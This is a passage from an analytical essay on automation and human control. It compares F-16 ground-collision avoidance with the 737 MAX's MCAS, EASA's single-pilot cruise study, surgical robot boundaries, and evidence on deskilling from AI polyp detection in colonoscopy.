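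Pilots could also practise their judgement while the autopilot flies, for example by working out where to start the descent before checking the computer's answer. This adds almost no risk and exercises the skills that seem to fade fastest, but it only helps if pilots do it.

### One pilot at the controls during the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that they can take turns resting, and the proposal would let airlines carry fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The study also looked at a more distant idea, flying an airliner with a single pilot from take-off to landing.

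*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a review of earlier work, surveys and interviews with people in the industry, and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other studied crews' workload, awareness and handling of failures in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

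Current European rules let one pilot of a two-person crew take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new proposal would extend the other pilot's time alone to two to two and a half hours. Earlier research suggested that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants. Crews reported difficulty working as a team again after a problem cut the rest short, and most crews in the failure experiment struggled to keep to the recovery period. Several pilots thought it unrealistic to sit and wait while a colleague dealt with an emergency.

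Flight 447 shows why those minutes matter. The continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain, who returned after about a minute and a half, could not work out what had happened. A pilot who had just woken up would be in no better position. The accident also provides little evidence that a second alert pilot is enough, because flight 447 crashed even though it had one who noticed the climb and said so.

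The proposal could even give pilots slightly more practice at landing. If pilots share the landings equally, each one lands every second flight in a crew of two, compared with every third flight in a crew of three. This small benefit has to be weighed against the loss of a colleague who can check each decision as it is made.

EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety with only one pilot on duty "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It did not find that flying this way is unsafe. The researchers could not judge how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. The open problems include detecting when the pilot is incapacitated, replacing the second pilot's cross-checks, and letting the only pilot on duty go to the toilet.

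The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the result as a sign that plans for single-pilot airliners had stalled for now, according to the magazine FLYER. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined the campaign against reducing crews. Unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the burden of proof reasonably falls on those who want to remove a safeguard.

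American regulators have also become stricter about some much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two, as Htin (2026) reported in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and to fatal accidents. The case shows that a rule allowing one pilot under strict conditions works only if operators keep to those conditions, but these jets differ too much from a new airliner to settle the European question.

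EASA's rulemaking now focuses on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, such as systems that reduce workload or monitor pilots' alertness. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also working towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. EASA will consider smaller crews again only if the new technology is first shown to improve safety on two-pilot flights.

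## Automation that acts only at the limit: F-16 ground avoidance and the Boeing 737 MAX

If the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 had stayed reliable, its computers would have kept the aircraft from stalling however far back the pilot pulled the stick. This is limit protection, which leaves the person in control and acts only when they are about to cross a dangerous limit. It reverses the roles in supervisory control, so the person does the work and the machine monitors. This division is sensible because a computer can monitor for a rare event without getting bored, and a person who does the work stays in practice.

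A human supervisor mostly fails by missing something, but for automation that acts only at the limit, stepping in wrongly is the worse mistake. If the machine misses a danger while a competent person is in control, that person will often avoid it anyway. If it steps in when nothing is wrong, it can turn a safe flight into an emergency. The ground-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter handles this problem well and has saved at least 13 pilots. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that handled it badly and contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

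### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

Warnings had not solved the problem. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed the number of unnecessary warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore. Warnings also can't help an unconscious pilot.

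The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls instead. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides on the flight tests, describes how it works:

1. The computer reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from instruments already on board.
2. It looks up the terrain ahead on a stored digital map, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This gives a simple side-on profile of the ground.
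3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. The recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull-up (in which the wings lift five times the aircraft's weight) and a climb.
4. It compares that path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. As long as the path clears the ground, it does nothing. When the path is about to touch, it checks its own data again, flies the recovery and gives control back to the pilot.

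A simplified calculation shows why the computer has to predict the path and cannot simply react to a low altitude. In a dive at a steady speed v and an angle γ below the horizon, a 5-g pull-up loses a height of

h = (v² / g) × ln[(5 − cos γ) / 4]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) in a 30-degree dive, that is 210 metres. If the aircraft needs another second to roll upright and start pulling, it loses 125 metres more, so the recovery has to start at least 335 metres above flat ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it has to start at about 970 metres.

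An alarm set to go off at a fixed height of 1,000 metres would leave the pilot less than a fifth of a second to pull up in the steep dive. In the shallow dive it would leave more than five seconds, and the pilot may be about to pull up anyway. Skoog's team therefore measured safety margins in time rather than distance. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), the Air Force meant the system to intervene within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return.

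Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off. They can also ask for a recovery themselves if they realise they are disoriented.

### Do no harm first

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three requirements that guided the system's design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

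It makes sense to put saving the pilot last when pilots rarely need the system. As an invented example, suppose that one flight in 100,000 would end in a collision with the ground without the system, and that the system prevents nearly all of these collisions. If a fault in the system caused a crash on one flight in 50,000, it would kill about twice as many pilots as the system saved. Even harmless unwanted pull-ups would be a problem, because pilots would switch the system off.

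To find out what pilots would regard as an unwanted pull-up, researchers had them fly towards terrain and recover by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. After a certain point, pilots no longer consider an automatic recovery premature. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which a recovery would still work, a period called the nuisance budget.

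This timing means the system can detect that a pilot is in trouble without a camera or a heart monitor. A skilled pilot flying low on purpose will nearly always pull up before the nuisance budget begins. If the aircraft is still heading for the ground after that, the pilot has probably fainted or misjudged the situation. Besides the right timing, pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive.

The test crews approached the limit gradually. They simulated every run first and began flying with at least four seconds to spare. For runs that imitated real accidents, they cut the margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, and stopped if they became uncomfortable. The planned tests included vertical dives and inverted flight. Wright-Patterson AFB, which houses the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that on the final flight the pilot flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without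 setting off the system.

Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, counted 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That record supports 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail. This limit is very good for a system that acts only when the pilot is about to crash, though it would be far too weak for one that flies the aircraft all the time. The count doesn't measure how often the system would act unnecessarily, which is why the low flights over the desert mattered.

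### Trust, and the risk of flying lower

Distrust delayed the system for years. By 2009, engineers had been developing it on a research F-16 for 22 years, and it had saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995. Skoog counted seven crashes and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide deck from a society of air safety investigators, presents the delay as a case where distrust caused deaths. Lee and See would call this disuse by a whole air force.

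Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they had come to accept the ground avoidance system. The main reason was that it did not activate unnecessarily. The pilots had also seen it work many times, and it used the same recovery maneuver they had been trained to fly. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so the pilot is not surprised by it.

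Test pilots trigger recoveries deliberately, so they have unusually good evidence of how much to trust the system. Most other pilots have to rely on what they hear about it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that the pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives.

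The arrows could also encourage risk-taking, because they show pilots how much lower they can go. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively and treat the system as a combat tool. Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots flew. A test director for the F-35 fighter told the Air Force Research Laboratory that pilots must not use the system as a crutch.

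Still, it gives pilots less reason to stop watching the ground than an autopilot does. A pilot who relied on it would get a violent pull-up at the last possible moment, in the middle of an attack, whereas an autopilot makes ordinary flying easier for hours at a time. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reported a warning from a US committee on private flying that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to this kind of crash.

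NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the latest count, quoting the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. She announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figures and describes plans for 2020 as still in the future, which suggests that the count is old.

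The figures also leave out the F-22, which has its own version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Counting a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the software. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two F-16 cases over Nevada that Popular Science describes, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up. The US Navy is also going to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

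### MCAS and two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, they produced extra lift that made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to help pilots feel an approaching stall through the controls, the kind of warning that the pilot of flight 447 lacked.

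MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it and move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stabiliser has four degrees of travel left and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees after each activation. The stabiliser then reaches the end of its travel during the third activation, in under a minute.

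The captain of flight 610 countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On older 737s, pulling back hard on the column would have interrupted a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS, so the pilots' most natural response did not stop MCAS.

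The pilots did not know they were fighting MCAS. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the manual did not mention the system and that pilots had no training in overriding it. He attributes this to the designers' belief that the system could not fail, but commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

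Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without the false stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that a failed sensor would also cause. The tests therefore measured how pilots handled a single fault, while the Lion Air crew had to interpret several alarms at once.

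Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but a second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. Shortly before the crash they apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Pilots need to know about a system that can take over their controls, but that knowledge was not enough to make MCAS safe.

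### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It also limits how far it moves the stabiliser so that the pilot can always hold the nose up with the column alone. The FAA required pilots to practise with the new system in a simulator.

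| | F-16 system | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Navigation data and a terrain map, with built-in checks | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors that must agree |
| Authority | Full control for one recovery, then back to the pilot | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, again and again | One activation, which the pilot can always overcome |
| What pilots are told | Arrows on the display show a recovery approaching | Nothing until after the first crash | Manual and simulator training |

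The F-16's computer takes full control, but only briefly and after checking its data, and then it stops. MCAS took a little control at a time, relied on one sensor, and activated repeatedly. Both aircraft otherwise left the pilot flying, so that can't explain why the F-16's system saved lives and MCAS led to deaths. The amount of control taken at a given moment can't explain it either, since the F-16's system took more.

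The Lion Air captain had his hands on the controls and felt every wrong movement. He made the right correction more than 20 times. Being in the action loop helped him catch the failure but did not give him enough authority to end it. Drivers who recognised a wrong swerve but could not overpower a stiff steering wheel in time had the same problem.

The redesign also has a drawback. With two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to shut MCAS off. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without MCAS. Flight 447 shows that shutting off a protection is dangerous when pilots have come to depend on it, because they may lose it while already dealing with a sensor failure.

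### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking brings limit protection to ordinary cars, and its benefits are easier to measure because so many cars have it. In January 2025, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, run by MITRE, published a comparison of cars from the 2015 to 2023 model years. Those with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than those without it. The reduction grew from 46% in the oldest cars to 52% in the newest. Frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were only 9% less frequent.

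In Cicchino's comparison, by contrast, partial driving automation brought no further reduction, although it may steer for hours at a time, while a driver may go years without noticing emergency braking.

Drivers probably do not rely too much on emergency braking because it does not make ordinary driving easier. They still have to steer and slow down for bends and traffic lights, so they have to keep looking at the road. The system also brakes so late and so hard that nobody would choose it for normal stops. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds may trust the brakes to prevent a collision, but the brakes will not keep the car in its lane.

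Limit protection can still change behaviour if people feel its benefit regularly. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply. Anti-lock brakes improve control in any hard stop on a slippery road, so the drivers had many chances to learn how aggressively they could drive. Automatic emergency braking gives drivers far fewer chances to learn this. The F-16's arrows are more like anti-lock brakes, because they show pilots exactly how much margin is left.

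Carmakers face the same trade-off as the F-16's designers between preventing crashes and avoiding unwanted activations. Ford set a strict threshold to avoid unwanted braking, and the system did not brake before the crashes in San Antonio or Philadelphia. The F-16's engineers could compare the aircraft's predicted path with a map of fixed terrain. A car's software has only seconds to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a sign in a faint radar return, so it can't achieve both aims nearly as well.

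### Can automation and human control both be high?

Shneiderman argues that designers do not have to choose between automation and human control. He thinks the ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank misled them, because each step towards automation takes something away from the person. His alternative is a diagram with automation on one axis and human control on the other. This gives four combinations, with his own examples:

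| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Digital cameras, thermostats |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

He wants designers of complex systems to aim for both high automation and high human control, but accepts low human control where a person has no time to act. He also warns of danger at the extremes, and gives MCAS as an example of excessive automation. To prevent excessive human control, he recommends interlocks, such as the one that stops pilots from using reverse thrust until landing gear sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground.

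The camera is a good example of his main claim, but an easy one, because the photographer and the camera control different things and seldom conflict. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera sets the aperture. In a diving F-16, the pilot and the computer may both try to control where the nose points. If one pushes down and the other pulls up, the aircraft can't do both, so one of them must have control at that moment. Continuous guidance on a steering wheel makes this choice less obvious, but someone still has to make it.

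The F-16's pilot has a great deal of control over the flight as a whole but almost none during a recovery. On Shneiderman's diagram, the system therefore belongs with the cameras for most of the flight and with the airbags for the few seconds when it takes over, but the diagram can't show this change. His claim holds for whole tasks but not for every moment within them. The override doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the final say to any conscious pilot, including a disoriented one who might cancel a correct recovery. The designers evidently preferred that risk to leaving pilots unable to stop an unnecessary recovery.

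Shneiderman's description of MCAS as excessive automation is less convincing. MCAS was a crude function that did one thing based on one sensor. Boeing fixed it by adding automation that compared sensors and limited repeated activation, which gave the pilots more control. This supports Shneiderman's main claim better than the camera does, because automation and human control increased together in a system where the pilot and the computer could conflict. But it also suggests that the amount of automation was never the problem. Shneiderman lists the single sensor and the missing training among the faults, although his axes represent neither. He also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, so for now a system's position on the diagram is a matter of judgement.

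Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that people must keep the leading role and ultimate authority over AI systems. It makes more sense to let people exercise that authority in advance than to require it at every moment, which would rule out saving an unconscious pilot. Test pilots helped decide how late the F-16's system should act, and a pilot who leaves it on accepts losing the controls for a few seconds if it detects an imminent crash. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had no chance to accept or refuse MCAS, because nobody had told them it existed.

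## Surgeons and endoscopists who keep hold of the instrument

Unlike the F-16's computer, which takes control from the pilot for a few seconds, some surgical robots enforce a limit without taking control. The surgeon moves the saw throughout, and the robot resists only when the saw reaches bone that should not be cut. Software that marks suspected polyps during a bowel examination does not control the instrument at all. In both designs the clinician makes every movement, but the machine takes over part of the judgement about where to stop cutting or where to look.

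### A boundary that the surgeon can feel

Stryker's Mako, a robot for knee and hip replacements, has an arm that holds the saw while the surgeon guides it by a handle. Before the operation, the surgeon plans where the implant will sit on a three-dimensional model of the patient's bones, made from a CT scan. This plan determines how much bone must be removed, and the edge of that volume becomes the boundary for the saw.

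In the operating theatre, the computer has to match the model to the real leg, a step called registration. The surgeon pins trackers to the bones so that a camera can follow them, then touches a series of points on the bone with a tracked probe. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the touched points closest to the model, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ |R pᵢ + t − mᵢ|²

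Each pᵢ is a point the surgeon touched, and mᵢ is the nearest point on the model's surface. After that, the computer can calculate where the saw is relative to the plan, even if the leg moves.

The surgeon can move the arm freely inside the planned volume. At the boundary, the arm's motors push back like a stiff spring, with more force the further the saw goes past it. Unlike this arm, a guided steering wheel applies force throughout the drive.

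The boundary is only as accurate as the registration. If the registration is off by a shift s and a small rotation α (in radians), a point at distance r from the axis of rotation can be misplaced by up to s + r × α. With a shift of 1 millimetre and a rotation of 2 degrees, the boundary could be off by 2.7 millimetres at a distance of 50 millimetres. The arm enforces a misplaced boundary as firmly as a correct one, and the surgeon cannot feel the difference. Surgeons therefore touch the bone with a probe at new points to check that the probe appears on the surface of the model, and recheck a fixed marker in case a tracker has slipped. Holding the saw helps only if the surgeon notices that the cut is in the wrong place, and a few millimetres are hard to judge by eye.

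In trials, these robots have made cuts more accurate. Cobb and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, tested an earlier robot of this kind on 28 knees that needed a partial replacement. The leg's alignment was within two degrees of the plan in every case with the robot, compared with 40% of cases with conventional instruments. Bell and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Accuracy of Component Positioning with Robotic-Assisted Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, randomised 139 patients. The front-to-back slope of the shin component was within two degrees of the target in 80% of the robot's patients and 22% of the others. For the rotation of the same component, the figures were 48% and 19%. A boundary limits the cut, but errors can also come from registration or cementing the implant.

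The benefit to patients was smaller. Blyth and colleagues followed the same 139 patients in *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017). Those who had robot-assisted surgery reported less pain for the first eight weeks, but after a year the two groups were doing about equally well.

Because these trials compared the robot with ordinary cutting guides, they show that the boundary helps surgeons cut precisely, but not whether a surgeon who holds the saw catches more errors than one who watches a robot cut.

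### A drill that stops itself

In *Automation in Surgery*, Luz, Mueller and colleagues studied a simpler kind of boundary called navigated control. A camera tracks a hand-held drill, and the computer stops the drill if it comes too close to a structure the surgeon must not damage. Researchers from the same group in Berlin and Leipzig tested it in 2011 with 14 medical students and newly qualified doctors. Each operated twice on an artificial skull, once with the system and once without. They had to remove infected bone behind the ear without hitting the facial nerve, a large vein or other delicate structures nearby.

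| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload, as rated by participants (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to react to a tone | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Correct answers about the patient's anatomy (out of 3) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

All three injuries happened without the system, as we would expect if it works. But three injuries are very few, and even if the system made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all of them would happen without it.

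Much of the extra time and frustration came from unnecessary stops, for instance when the camera lost sight of the drill. Participants then had to look up from the microscope to find out why. Even so, their heart rates rose less with the system, perhaps because they were less afraid of injuring the patient.

The system had a small effect on situation awareness. Participants using it knew less about the particular anatomy in front of them, but they could judge the drill's distance from the delicate structures about as well as without it. Two other measures of awareness did not clearly change.

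In a second experiment, on learning, 21 medical students practised the operation five times, 11 with the automatic stop and ten without, and then all of them operated without it. Both groups improved, and nobody caused an injury in the final operation. The researchers suggested that the system acted like training wheels, because students still had to find their own way and the drill stopped only when they were about to make a mistake.

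That is encouraging, but the test could easily have missed a difference. The students had caused only three injuries in total before the training, so there was little room for one group to improve more than the other. The difference between the groups in how much the quality of their work changed was also close to statistical significance. And we can learn little from five practice operations about a surgeon who uses such a system for ten years.

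When seven experienced surgeons tried the system, their work improved and they showed less physical strain, but they too took longer. *Automation in Surgery: The Surgeons' Perspective*, a survey of 213 German surgeons, covered older systems that only display the instrument's position. The surgeons trusted these systems and thought that only inexperienced colleagues risked losing skill. People are poor judges of their own loss of skill, but researchers have measured it in colonoscopy.

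### Boxes around polyps

A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The endoscopist, the doctor who handles it, pushes it to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining to find and remove adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still steers, decides whether each box marks a real polyp and removes the polyp.

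The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, found relative gains of 2% to 36%, depending on the product. In all the trials it reviewed, endoscopists knew whether the AI was on, which may have affected how hard they looked.

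*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday care. In the study, 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities received the devices and 97 others served as the comparison. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The devices made no difference to the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that can also become cancerous. This is mildly reassuring, because endoscopists who had started waiting for the software to mark polyps would probably have missed more of the kinds it marks poorly.

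Not every trial found a gain. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that detection by experienced endoscopists in a German trial was similar with and without AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found that the additional adenomas detected with AI were mostly tiny at centres that already had high detection rates. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI also leads endoscopists to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI prevents bowel cancer or deaths from the disease.

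The benefit may also fade during the working day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In the first three procedures of an endoscopist's day, the detection rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without it. From the fourth procedure on, it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered both rates, but only the rate with AI fell. The study attributes the drop to fatigue from repeated alerts, though endoscopists could also have searched less carefully when the AI was on.

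### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues studied how routine use of AI affects endoscopists' own detection. Four Polish centres installed the same system in November and December 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while staff got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

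| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

If the AI caused this, the endoscopists became worse at searching, which the AI had partly taken over, even though they still made every movement of the instrument themselves. Pilots who fly by hand but follow the flight director are in a similar position. Reduced visual searching is a plausible mechanism, since an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was also looking for polyps.

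But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons not recorded, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill.

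Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have tired the endoscopists. That is possible, but the count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the endoscopists may not have been much busier overall. Osmani's better objection is that three months is a short time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill. The endoscopists may only have changed their habits.

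The detection rate with AI on is the most awkward result for the deskilling explanation. If the endoscopist and the software miss polyps independently, the share that both miss is

m = h × a

where h is the share the endoscopist misses and a is the share the software misses. Say the endoscopist misses 25% and the software 20%, so that together they miss 5%. If the endoscopist gets worse and misses 40%, together they still miss only 8%. A decline in searching should therefore be obvious on days without AI and barely visible on days with it. In Poland, detection with AI was lower than the same endoscopists had managed without any AI a few months earlier.

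That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, something lowered detection even when the AI was helping. The patients may have had fewer adenomas. Endoscopists may also have become less thorough at bringing the whole lining into view, which would lower detection because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because the endoscopists in the comparison group have already lost some skill. In their data, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the earlier rate was 28.4%. The study included no similar centres that never got the AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

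Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by lower ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study is decent evidence that detection fell at these four centres, but weak evidence that AI caused the drop. The researchers told critics that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

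### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

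| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

This does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These endoscopists also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have paid little attention to it and had no reason to search less. The measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding them.

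Pedersen and colleagues point to the timing of the tests. They tested people who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any decline may therefore be temporary. That would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit, and it would mean the problem is greatest for someone who normally has AI and loses it for a day.

However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in the same situation in Japan. One hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the same endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. Three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

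Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, 31 against 16 in groups of equal size. This might mean that the boxes distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 25. The counts of high-grade adenomas, the next most serious finding, were nearly equal at 79 and 72.

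Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* argues that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a box around a small polyp seems unlikely to make an endoscopist overlook one.

### Keeping the clinician searching

A lost skill matters only if someone still needs it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to. The new instruments had become good enough to handle the complications as well. Endoscopists still need to be able to find polyps themselves, because polyp software doesn't help much with flat polyps and can't help at all when it is switched off.

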